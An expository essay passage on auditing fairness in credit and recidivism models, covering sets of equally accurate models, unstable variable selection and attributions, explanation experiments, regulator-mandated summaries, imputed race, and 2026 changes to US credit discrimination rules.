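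The same reasoning applies to a small racial group. If a group's height on the race curve already fits best, moving it by $\delta$ raises the average loss by at most $\pi\delta^2/8$, where $\pi$ is the group's share of the data. If we treat the EBM's loss of 0.586 on COMPAS as the minimum and allow 1% more, the height for Black defendants, who make up just over half the data, could move by 0.3 in log-odds even if no other curve adjusted. The height for the 11 Native American defendants could move by more than 5, which multiplies the odds by over 150. At that tolerance, accuracy barely constrains the curve's height for them.

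Error bands can be much narrower than the full range of curves that fit well. InterpretML's error bounds and the bands in *Distill-and-Compare* come from refitting on different samples, so they show how much the curve from one procedure varies. Zhong and colleagues also tried to map the set of well-fitting models by refitting EBMs on resampled data, but the refitted models could be too similar to one another to cover it.

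The method can also return the curve in the set closest to one a user requests. An auditor could use this to check whether a model with a flat race curve would predict equally well. But a vendor could also find such a model this way and publish it, even though proxies for race still affected its predictions.

### What the ranges depend on

The tolerance strongly affects the result. In the example with models A and B, the threshold of 62.5 was about 1.2% above the lowest possible error. Raising it to 10%, the tolerance Fisher and colleagues used for COMPAS, moves the upper end of the range from 1.09 to 1.23. The set then includes a model that assigns race an effect of about seven points when the true effect is two. A vendor and a critic could each choose a defensible tolerance and report very different ranges, so an auditor should fix the tolerance in advance or show results for several.

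A feature's importance can also depend on the type of model. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a set of good decision trees with a set that mixes several model types. The feature recording that a person has no priors had an importance close to either zero or one in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set. A range calculated for trees may therefore not hold for a score produced by another type of model.

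When features are correlated, scrambling only one of them can also create unrealistic people. Scrambling age, for instance, can produce a 19-year-old with twenty priors, and the model's error on such a person has little bearing on real cases. Fisher and colleagues propose a conditional version that swaps values only among people who match on the other features. If exact matches are rare, it swaps only the part of the feature that the others cannot predict. With a straight-line prediction of race from the postcode, model B's reliance falls from 1.08 to 1.05.

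The conditional version is narrower because it leaves out whatever race and the postcode have in common, which is exactly what an auditor concerned about proxies wants to examine. Model A scores 1.00 on both versions, so the auditor still has to measure its group gap separately.

Correlated features can also replace one another across models in the set. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) counts how often each feature appears among near-best sparse linear models. In one comparison, a feature replaced its neighbour and had similar importance, which suggests the two were nearly interchangeable.

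The calculations can take a lot of time and memory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that list the good models from those that find only the extremes of some property, such as importance. Listing is slow even for small trees, and Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, call the memory and time it needs immense. Their approximation cuts both by orders of magnitude and regularly recovers almost all the good models. Finding the extremes is manageable for linear models and some flexible ones, but Fisher and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that sparse GAMs have so many possible arrangements of steps that a person may struggle to take them in.

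### Choosing a fairer model from the set

If many models predict equally well, a developer can choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a framework for choosing such a model and for auditing an existing one, and illustrates it with recidivism data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on legal scholarship by Emily Black and others to argue that a model such as COMPAS almost always has a less discriminatory alternative that performs as well.

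Such an alternative may still have a large gap, especially if it must be short. Langlade and colleagues searched the COMPAS data for the points tables most favourable to Black defendants. They limited the error as in their credit card example, but set the allowance at a fifth instead of a tenth. With five nonzero coefficients, even the most favourable table predicted reoffending for Black defendants 18.7 percentage points more often than for everyone else. When they reduced the allowance to a hundredth, no table with fewer than 14 nonzero coefficients was accurate enough. These figures also come from small samples.

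A developer is unlikely to find the fairest model by luck. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that models drawn at random from the set were much less fair than the fairest ones in it. They advise companies to allow the largest loss of accuracy they can accept when they search, because the number of candidates grows quickly with it. With a large dataset, the average candidate will lose that full amount, so the company should expect to lose it too. Their set includes every possible assignment of yes and no to the people in the data, many of which no ordinary learning method could produce, so the gain in fairness available in practice may be smaller.

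Equally accurate models can also give different predictions for the same person. Langlade and colleagues cite a result that if the best model is wrong in 25% of cases, another equally accurate model could give a different prediction in up to 50% of cases. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which predictions varied most near the decision boundary and disproportionately for people from minority groups.

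In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and found much less disagreement than the worst case. They used data on 17,542 releases to build points tables with up to 43 features, in which signs of rehabilitation could only lower the score. They then searched the tables within 1% of the best for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

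The search produced 78 tables whose coefficients varied widely. Yet two tables picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of them. For tables with an average error of 35%, about the same as that of the table the search started from, the 91% figure could in theory have been as low as about 54%. An auditor comparing two of these tables might think they represented different policies, even though they would treat most people the same way.

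When the tables disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the person's 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Among people released in 2019, this policy missed 31% of those who returned to prison and wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not. RisCanvi missed 84% and wrongly flagged 5%.

The search for fairer tables made less difference on the 2019 releases than on the training data. On the training data, the lowest-score policy reduced the largest gap in false positive rates between groups from 30 percentage points with the original tables to 14. On the 2019 releases, the average gap was already only 2.5 points with the original tables, and the policy reduced it to 0.5. The largest gap in false negative rates was 5.9 points with both the original tables and the policy.

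## Mortgage pricing: the selected variables change and the group gap stays

Singh and Castillo's search produced models that looked different but treated most people alike. A lender can get a similar result by refitting a model to a new sample of borrowers. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, demonstrate this with simulated mortgage applicants. They also show that the gap between racial groups may change little when a lender withholds race from the model, as US credit law requires.

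Gillis and Spiess based their simulation on mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The records show which applications lenders approved but not which borrowers later defaulted, so the researchers derived default probabilities from the approval decisions, adjusted them to match published default rates, and simulated the defaults. Race has no direct effect on default in their model, although groups can default at different rates because they differ in other ways. Each algorithm learned from 2,000 simulated borrowers with about fifty variables each, then predicted default for 2,000 new ones. Gillis and Spiess assume the lender bases prices directly on these predictions, so a gap in predicted risk becomes a gap in prices.

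### Withholding race and its closest correlates

The first experiment compared the risks that three random forests predicted for White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. One forest used every variable including race, another left out race, and the last left out race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The groups' predictions differed when the forest used race, and much of the difference remained when it didn't. Also dropping the ten correlated variables narrowed the gap but did not close it. The essay shows these gaps only as plots, so readers have to judge their size by eye.

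Gillis and Spiess argue that when a dataset has many variables, the others can jointly reconstruct the one the lender left out. This happens in the constructed example with 27 features, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the gap remains here, because race had no effect of its own for the other variables to pick up. In the notation of the constructed example, $a$ is zero and the whole gap is $bD$, which remains when the group marker is removed from the model. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that if groups differ on other predictors of default, withholding race leaves prices about as unequal as before. It is less clear whether those prices are fair. The simulated risks come from lenders' decisions in 1990, and if those lenders discriminated, the effects of the other variables may include some of that discrimination.

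Withholding race can even widen a gap. Gillis and Spiess give the example of a credit score that favours loans from mainstream banks over loans from finance companies, which minority borrowers may use more often. Such a score is a poorer guide to a minority borrower's risk. A model that has race as an input can give the score less weight for these borrowers, which a model without race cannot do. The same effect can occur in the constructed example if the postcode index makes group 1 look riskier than it is, so that the marker's true effect is −3 instead of 10. The group gap is then 2 points with the marker in the model and 4.25 points without it.

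### Ten samples, ten lists of variables

In the second experiment, Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted a lasso version of logistic regression to each. After they converted categories to yes-or-no variables, the lasso had more than eighty variables to choose from. It kept some of them in every sample, but the others varied with little discernible pattern. Gillis and Spiess also plotted predicted risk by group for the first three samples. The distributions looked alike across samples, although an individual borrower's prediction could still differ.

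This happens because a sample determines the combined effect of two similar variables much more precisely than it determines each one's share. Take a linear model with two standardized features whose correlation is $r$. With $n$ people and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the least-squares coefficients vary from sample to sample as follows:

$$\mathrm{SD}(\hat b_1+\hat b_2)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}\qquad \mathrm{SD}(\hat b_1-\hat b_2)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-r}}$$

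Suppose that $r$ is 0.95, both true coefficients are 0.2, and $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is 0.05. The sum of the estimates is 0.4, give or take 0.05. Their difference should be zero, but it typically misses by about 0.32. The lasso drops a feature whose estimate is small enough, so chance decides which one survives. Here are three plausible samples, with a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.117 and two groups whose averages differ by 0.5 on both features:

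| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares coefficients | 0.35 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.35 |
| Lasso coefficients | 0.28 and 0 | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0 and 0.28 |
| Group gap | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

An auditor who considers the first feature a proxy for race would reject the model from sample 1 and approve the one from sample 3, although both have the same gap. A lender could exploit this by refitting the model until the suspicious variable drops out. The list of selected variables is also weak evidence against a lender, because a suspicious variable may have been selected by chance and may add no more to the gap than its neighbour would have. A variable missing from the list, however, has no direct effect on anyone's price.

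This makes it harder to apply US discrimination law. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity is not enough for a disparate impact claim, and that the plaintiff must point to a policy that caused it. In mortgage lawsuits from around 2008, borrowers could point to the policy of letting brokers add to the lender's base rate at their discretion. With an algorithm, the obvious counterpart to such a policy would be a variable that raises prices for one group, but Gillis and Spiess argue that the selected variables are too unstable to be treated this way.

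The gap stays the same in the table because the groups differ equally on both features. If they differed by 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second, the gap would be 0.14 in sample 1 and 0.03 in sample 3. Plots from three simulated samples cannot show how often the gap stays the same among real borrowers. The gap varied widely across Langlade and colleagues' credit card tables.

### Ranking variables by importance

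An auditor could rank a model's variables by importance instead of checking only which ones it includes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on such audits. Their theorem covers attribution methods such as SHAP, which assign each feature a share of the credit for a model's predictions. Ideally, a ranking of features would be faithful (it matches the model's attributions), stable (it stays the same when someone retrains the model) and complete (it orders every pair of features).

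The proof is short. Suppose two correlated features are so alike that some training runs give the first a higher attribution and others give the second a higher one. A complete ranking has to put one of them ahead, say the first. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every run, so it is unfaithful to the runs in which the second feature had the higher attribution.

The theorem about fairness audits applies this to a proxy for a protected attribute and a neutral feature. If the two are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, swapping their names changes nothing, so each ranks higher in half of all training runs. An auditor who examines one trained model and flags the proxy if it outranks the neutral feature will therefore flag it half the time. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree half the time. Caraker and colleagues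 verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The theorem applies only if training involves some randomness. With random sampling of rows and columns turned off in XGBoost, 50 training runs produced identical rankings. The two features must also be about equally important. The theorem allows a difference that is small compared with the variation between runs, but the probability is exactly one half only when there is no difference. If the proxy's attribution is higher on average by one standard deviation of that variation, the paper's formula implies that the audit flags it 84% of the time.

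Real data only sometimes meet these conditions. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, but the ranking within each pair was stable because one feature was clearly more important. In the German Credit dataset, the order of occupation and telephone ownership had a flip rate of 40% across five runs. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order reversed in more than 10% of the runs. The paper's claim that audits of this kind are "provably unreliable under collinearity" is too broad, because correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable.

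In the paper's hypothetical lending example, an auditor finds that zip code, a proxy for race, is a model's third most important feature. After retraining, zip code falls to eighth and income bracket rises to third. Caraker and colleagues assume a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8 between the two features. But in their simulations, features with a correlation of 0.7 stopped changing order once their effects differed by 20%, and features with a correlation of 0.8 stopped once their effects differed by 50%. Zip code and income would therefore need almost equal effects for the example to work.

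They also simulated the reasons that US lenders must give to applicants they refuse. With five income features correlated at 0.7, 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

Their remedy, DASH, is to train many models independently, average each feature's attribution across them, and report features as tied when the averages can't separate them. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced flips between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Features that are more alike require more models. To keep the flip rate at 5%, an auditor needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, across runs, of the difference between the two features' attributions. For one pair of measurements in a breast cancer dataset, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about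 0.15, which implies about 120 models. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), presents evidence that independent training largely removes the problem in linear data with highly correlated features and is the most effective remedy for nonlinear data.

The average describes the models that a training procedure tends to produce, but a lender uses only one of them. If that model relies on zip code, an audit that flags zip code is correct, and reporting a tie would understate the model's reliance on it. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed model has a reproducible ranking. They recommend that someone debugging a deployed model report its own attributions alongside the average, with a warning that the model's attributions are unstable. Neither ranking measures a group gap. In the lasso table, the more important feature changes from sample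 1 to sample 3 while the gap stays at 0.14.

### Whether people notice a proxy

Even with a correct explanation of the right model, an auditor still has to recognise a proxy for a sensitive attribute. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants saw a model's prediction for each small-loan applicant and judged whether the applicant would repay on time.

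The applicants came from about 14,000 real loans on the lending site Prosper, but the researchers invented their genders, assigning them so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw a university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. The models were logistic regressions trained on these data, so they favoured men either directly or through the university. In the first round, each participant judged five men and five women, and the model approved three of the men and two of the women.

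Of the participants, 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, much like the contributions in the invented loan model. The other 144 saw only the prediction. The table shows how the first group's answers differed from the second's:

| Effect of showing the explanation | Participants who saw gender | Participants who saw university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model as fair across genders (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
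| Share citing unfairness as a reason to disagree with the model | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Approval rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Approval rate for men | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points (not significant) |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The explanation helped people notice the unfairness when it included a bar for gender, but not when it included one for the university. For the university version, the 95% interval for the change in rating runs from about −0.06 to +0.28, which rules out a similar effect. In both versions, the explanation led participants to approve fewer women. Some participants who saw the university chart took it as information about the school's quality. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People who trusted AI more in general rated the university model as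 fairer, but trust made no significant difference to ratings of the gender model.

Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points in the gender version and 2 points in the university version. These gains are weak evidence for using explanations, because the researchers measured accuracy against outcomes in which women repaid less often by design. Goyal and colleagues also cite a rental housing experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations led to less fair decisions even after participants lost access to the model.

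Before a second round of ten applicants, participants learned that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats an approval rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Some participants in the university version also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Among those who had explanations, the two disclosures together lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 and raised the ratio of women's to men's approvals by 0.16. Learning only about the failed test lowered the rating by 0.43 and raised the ratio by 0.10. Among those without explanations, the two disclosures lowered the rating by 0.42 but did not significantly change the ratio.

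Every group had a disclosure in the second round, so practice, or the survey questions about fairness between rounds, may explain part of these changes. The disclosures also did little more than undo the harm from the explanations. People who had explanations and both disclosures recognised the unfairness more often than people who had no explanations or disclosures, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. The participants were laypeople. A trained auditor would probably know to look for women's colleges, but many proxies are much less obvious.

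### Testing prices on a chosen population

Gillis and Spiess recommend that regulators examine the prices that a lender's rule produces rather than the variables it uses. Regulators can do this before the lender offers anyone a loan, because an algorithm can price loans for any set of borrowers, real or invented. In what Gillis and Spiess call discrimination stress testing, a regulator would apply each lender's rule to the same test population and compare the prices for each group. Lenders would not need to collect data on race, because the test population would already include it. The test would show the gap of 0.14 in each of the three lasso samples, whichever feature the model had kept.

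The group gap depends on the population. Gillis and Spiess divided their simulated borrowers between Suffolk County, which covers some of the more urban parts of the Boston area, and more rural areas. The same random forest produced similar predictions for the racial groups in the rural areas and quite different ones in Suffolk County. Likewise, the address curve's gap of 0.28 in the loan model would be zero in a town where both groups moved equally often.

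A regulator could therefore test a lender's rule on the communities that the lender serves, or on a population that makes the test harder because many characteristics correlate with race. Gillis and Spiess advise regulators to keep the exact sample secret, so that lenders can't design rules that look fair only on that sample. But then an honest lender can't check in advance whether it will pass. The test population would also have to include every variable that any lender's rule uses, and that would be difficult if lenders use different sources of data.

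The regulator must also decide which borrowers to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. US courts ask whether "similarly situated" people received different terms, but Gillis and Spiess found little guidance on which characteristics make people similar. A price difference that comes from borrowers' addresses counts as a disparity if the regulator considers only income, credit score and job tenure, but the algorithm passes by definition if the regulator includes everything that predicts default. Gillis and Spiess regard the choice of characteristics as a moral and political one for lawmakers and regulators.

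## Consumer credit: should a regulator require simple models?

Discrimination stress testing requires a regulator that can run a lender's algorithm on any applicants it chooses. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator that sees only a short summary of the algorithm, because the full version is either too complex to understand or kept secret by the lender. This regulator could require lenders to use models simple enough to read in full, or it could allow complex models and set limits on their summaries. Blattner and colleagues conclude that allowing complex models is usually better for both the regulator and the lender, provided the summary covers the right features.

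### What a summary lets a regulator control

The paper treats regulation as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose aims differ. The agent is the lender, who wants the lowest mean squared error. The principal is the regulator, who also cares about accuracy but counts the group gap as a cost:

$$\text{regulator's cost} = \text{mean squared error} + \lambda \times \text{group gap}$$

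The summary, which the paper calls an explanation, is a linear regression of the model's own predictions on a few features. The regulator decides what the coefficients in this regression must be, and the lender picks the most accurate model that complies. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender then keeps its preferred model and changes only the part that the summary describes:

$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta^P + \left(f^A(x) - x_S'\beta^A\right)$$

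Here $f^A$ is the model the lender would choose freely, $x_S$ are the features in the summary, $\beta^A$ are their coefficients in the lender's model, and $\beta^P$ are the coefficients the regulator demands.

Take an invented lender that predicts repayment from two facts, whether an applicant has late payments and whether her credit history is short. Each is true of half the applicants, and neither makes the other more likely. The two groups are the same size and have late payments equally often, but 70% of minority applicants have short histories, against 30% of majority applicants. The regulator would accept 12.5 more units of squared error to close one point of the gap. The table gives the predicted chance of repayment in percent, and counts only the error that each policy adds:

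| Policy | No late payments, long history | No late payments, short history | Late payments, long history | Late payments, short history | Group gap | Added squared error | Regulator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93 | 87 | 77 | 63 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| Summary covers late payments | 93 | 87 | 77 | 63 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| Summary covers credit history | 88 | 92 | 72 | 68 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
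| Simple model, late payments only | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 29 | 29 |

In the lender's own model, late payments lower the score by 20 points on average and a short credit history lowers it by 10. A one-feature summary describes the model best if it uses late payments, which account for 78% of the variation in scores. But both groups have late payments equally often, so changing that coefficient can't narrow the gap between them. A summary that uses short credit history describes the scores poorly, but it lets the regulator remove the gap by setting one coefficient to zero.

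The simple model also removes the gap, but it does not capture that a short history matters more for people with late payments. It therefore costs the regulator slightly more than a well-aimed audit and much less than a badly aimed one. The paper's first theorem gives the general condition. Auditing a complex model is better for the regulator than requiring a simple one if and only if

$$\min_\beta E\left[(f^A - f^P - x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\right] < \min_\beta E\left[(f^P - x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\right]$$

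where $f^P$ is the regulator's ideal model, $S_1$ the features in the summary and $S_2$ those in the simple model. The left side measures how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator the summary misses. The right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal model the simple one misses, which is 4 in the example. The left side is 0 if the summary covers credit history and 25 if it covers late payments.

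Disagreement about a group gap is proportional to how well the features predict group membership. The best features for the summary are therefore the strongest proxies, whether or not they matter much for repayment. In the paper's condition for this case, the factor that multiplies the error in predicting group membership should be squared but isn't. In the example, the printed formula gives 1 instead of 25 for the late-payments summary, which makes that audit wrongly appear better than the simple model. This mistake doesn't affect the advice about which features to choose.

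If the regulator and the lender agree about every applicant's risk but care about different populations, they have no reason to disagree about a flexible model. A model with few features can create a conflict, because the same coefficients must fit different kinds of applicants, and the best overall fit depends on who applies. This supports the concern that sparse models serve small groups badly. However, the proof does not account for limited data, and a flexible model may also predict badly for a group with few records.

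### The credit card experiment

To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, about 20% of whom belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They trained models on 80% of the files to predict default within 24 months from 518 variables, which did not include race or ethnicity. The complex models used boosted trees, and the simple models were linear regressions on five variables chosen by a lasso. The summaries also covered five variables. A general-purpose summary used those that best predict repayment, and a targeted summary used those that best predict minority status.

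The approval gap is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's if the lender accepts everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. These are the results on the held-back files in the July 2023 version of the paper:

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
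| Lender's complex model, general-purpose summary | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's complex model, targeted summary | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's simple model | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Regulator's complex model | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 |

The paper's introduction states that a very simple model reduces the approval gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but in the results 1.00 is the gap that remains. The regulator's simple model removes 3.55 of the 4.55 points, and the lender's removes 2.76. Simple models therefore reduce the gap much more than the introduction suggests. The lender's simple model also has a smaller gap than its unconstrained complex one. This is consistent with the constructed example, where a model without the group marker reproduced more of the group gap as it gained features.

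The targeted summary still gives a smaller approval gap and a lower error than either simple model. Its advantage is less clear for lenders that also use scores to set interest rates or credit limits, because the gap in average predicted repayment is still 3.98 points, compared with 3.48 under the regulator's simple model. The audit does better on the regulator's own measure of cost because the complex model is more accurate.

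Blattner and colleagues write that constraints on summaries reduce the approval gap "with only a small cost in predictive power". The unconstrained model explains 28% of the variation in repayment. The targeted constraint lowers this to about 21%, the same as a logistic regression using only a commercial credit score. The lender's simple model explains 15%.

About 85% of the accuracy that the simple model loses comes from its having only five variables. A linear regression on apparently all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. The experiment is therefore a better test of sparsity than of transparency in general. It did not include a GAM or a conventional points table, though the paper does report similar patterns with ten and twenty variables.

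### Which variables each summary covered

The general-purpose summary consisted mostly of measures of past credit trouble, such as the share of accounts ever delinquent and the number ever 60 or more days late. The targeted summary included the average credit card limit and whether the borrower was a "transactor", someone who pays off the card in full. Blattner and colleagues link these variables to access to credit, which historical exclusion may have affected. With the other summary variables held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in the average limit lowered predicted default by 4.0 points in the lender's model but raised it by 0.8 points under the constraint.

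Targeting made little difference in a second application, where the regulator worried about defaults in a recession. Past credit trouble predicts both ordinary defaults and sensitivity to a downturn, so the two summaries covered similar variables. The error in the bad state was 0.1564 with the general-purpose summary and 0.1555 with the targeted one.

Two of the five targeted variables record missing information about the same recent card and are nearly duplicates. A rule that named particular variables could therefore have the same problem of unstable variable selection that Gillis and Spiess found in mortgage data. The model also assumes that lenders use their remaining freedom only to improve their predictions, although some might use it to hide differences from the audit.

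### The case for scorecards

For this audit, the regulator first has to build its own preferred complex model to decide what the coefficients should be. That requires data like the lender's, along with labels for group membership. With a scorecard, which is a short table of points, a clerk can check from the file whether the lender applied the published rule, although measuring the gap between groups still requires data on the groups.

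A scorecard also makes it easier to give refused applicants the reasons that US law requires, because the lender can name the items on which they lost the most points. When a model uses hundreds of correlated variables, chance may determine which one comes out as the main reason, as in the simulation by Caraker and colleagues.

Applicants can also contest a scorecard more easily. In the invented example, the summary of credit history removes the gap on average but produces an odd result for individuals. Among people with no late payments, those with a short history now score 92 and those with a long one score 88. If the lender required 90, it would have to tell a customer with no late payments that it rejected her because her credit history was too long. The regulator couldn't see this problem from the summary, which shows only that history has no average effect.

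Scorecards can lead to worse lending decisions, which hurt both lenders and applicants. In the recession application, under normal conditions, the lender's simple model accepted 63% of people who went on to default, compared with 53% for its complex model. The simple model also accepted slightly fewer of those who repaid, 88% against 90%. Requiring simple models is easier to justify where a few features predict almost as well as many, as in the recidivism data, or where no regulator has the data and staff for a targeted audit.

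### Auditing without recorded race

Mortgage lenders in the United States must record applicants' race and ethnicity, but Regulation B, which implements the main credit discrimination law, generally bars other lenders from collecting this information. Auditors who want to measure gaps between groups therefore estimate applicants' race and ethnicity, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each group, BISG multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's population who live in the applicant's neighbourhood. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100% across groups.

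Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its White residents. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.008% for Black residents and 0.003% for White residents. The first is 73% of the total, so BISG estimates a 73% chance that a resident with that surname is Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near one another.

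*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, March 2026) shows how mistaken labels affect a measured gap. Each labelled group contains some people from other groups, so its average is a mixture. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to a minority, 80% of those labelled as minority are minority, and 5% of those labelled as majority are minority. The labels are right for 92% of people, yet the measured gap is only 0.80 − 0.05 = 75% of the true one.

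This shrinkage is expected when the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. When they are related, the measured gap can also be too large. For example, a lender might charge 10% interest in one neighbourhood and 6% in another, with 60% of minority borrowers and 30% of majority borrowers living in the higher-rate one. The true gap in average rates is 1.2 percentage points. An auditor who guessed race from the neighbourhood alone would report four points, because the address determines both the guessed race and the interest rate.

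Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions when they linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by zip code. They also cite two mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated disparities. The March 2026 result therefore shows that imputed race can distort an audit, but auditors cannot correct the distortion by scaling up every estimate. Their data concern insurance, but the algebra applies to any regression that uses imputed groups.

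The credit card experiment has the same weakness, because Blattner and colleagues imputed minority status from names and addresses. The real approval gap could be larger or smaller than the 4.55 points they found. The targeted summary also used the variables that best predict the imputed label, which may not be the best predictors of actual group membership.

### Measuring what a feature reveals

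Lenders also examine variables one at a time before using them. Black and colleagues report that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables but have no clear guidance on which variables belong on each list. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, November 2026) proposes a test that measures a feature's proxy capacity, which is how well someone could reconstruct a protected attribute from that feature. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

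A correlation averages over all of a feature's values and can miss the revealing ones. If half of all applicants are women and 2% of the women attended a women's college, attendance has a correlation of only 0.10 with sex, even though every applicant who attended one is a woman. Sharma therefore looks for the value, or range of values, with the highest share of group members and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold $T$.

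The threshold depends on the group's size. If $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants, then

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where $B$, the Bayes factor, is how many times more common the values are among group members than among everyone else. With $B = 10$, the threshold is 91% for a group that makes up half of applicants and 24% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of 19 for the larger group and about 614 for the smaller, so it would almost never flag a proxy for a small minority.

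The lender has to choose $B$ and the smallest range of values to examine. Very small ranges produce false alarms. For the 3% group, two members in a range of five people would exceed the 24% threshold, and about one such range in 120 would contain at least two by chance. Sharma recommends confidence intervals and corrections for testing many ranges. The framework also lowers the threshold when lenders have to estimate race, because the estimates pull the shares towards the group's overall share.

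Lenders usually remove a variable they identify as a proxy. Sharma would instead keep the variable and add a correction to each person's value. A neural network or boosted trees calculate the correction from the other features, and training balances reducing the variable's proxy capacity against keeping the correction small. In tests on synthetic data and a public dataset, keeping the adjusted features gave better predictions than removing them would have.

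The test examines each feature separately, so it can miss proxies that work together, like the 27 features in the constructed example. A lender could reduce the proxy capacity of every feature and still have a large group gap. The adjustment also makes a model harder to read, because a curve for "length of credit history" would show the length plus a correction based on many other facts.

### US credit law in December 2026

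The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance and those who exercise their rights under consumer credit law. From 1977, Regulation B contained an "effects test", which allowed claims of disparate impact.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the effects test from Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that ECOA does not recognise such liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, and the agency had never taken this position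 before.

Under the new official commentary, neutral criteria violate ECOA only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. If an algorithm uses credit limits because they predict default, the CFPB does not consider the resulting gap between groups a violation, however large. High proxy capacity would not establish a violation without evidence of intent. The rule's other changes concern discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, so lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit.

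The CFPB bases its reading on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that mention the effects of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the agency finds no such language in ECOA. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which states that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA allows these claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does, and two have held that it does, with little analysis. The agency acknowledges that courts ultimately decide what the statute means.

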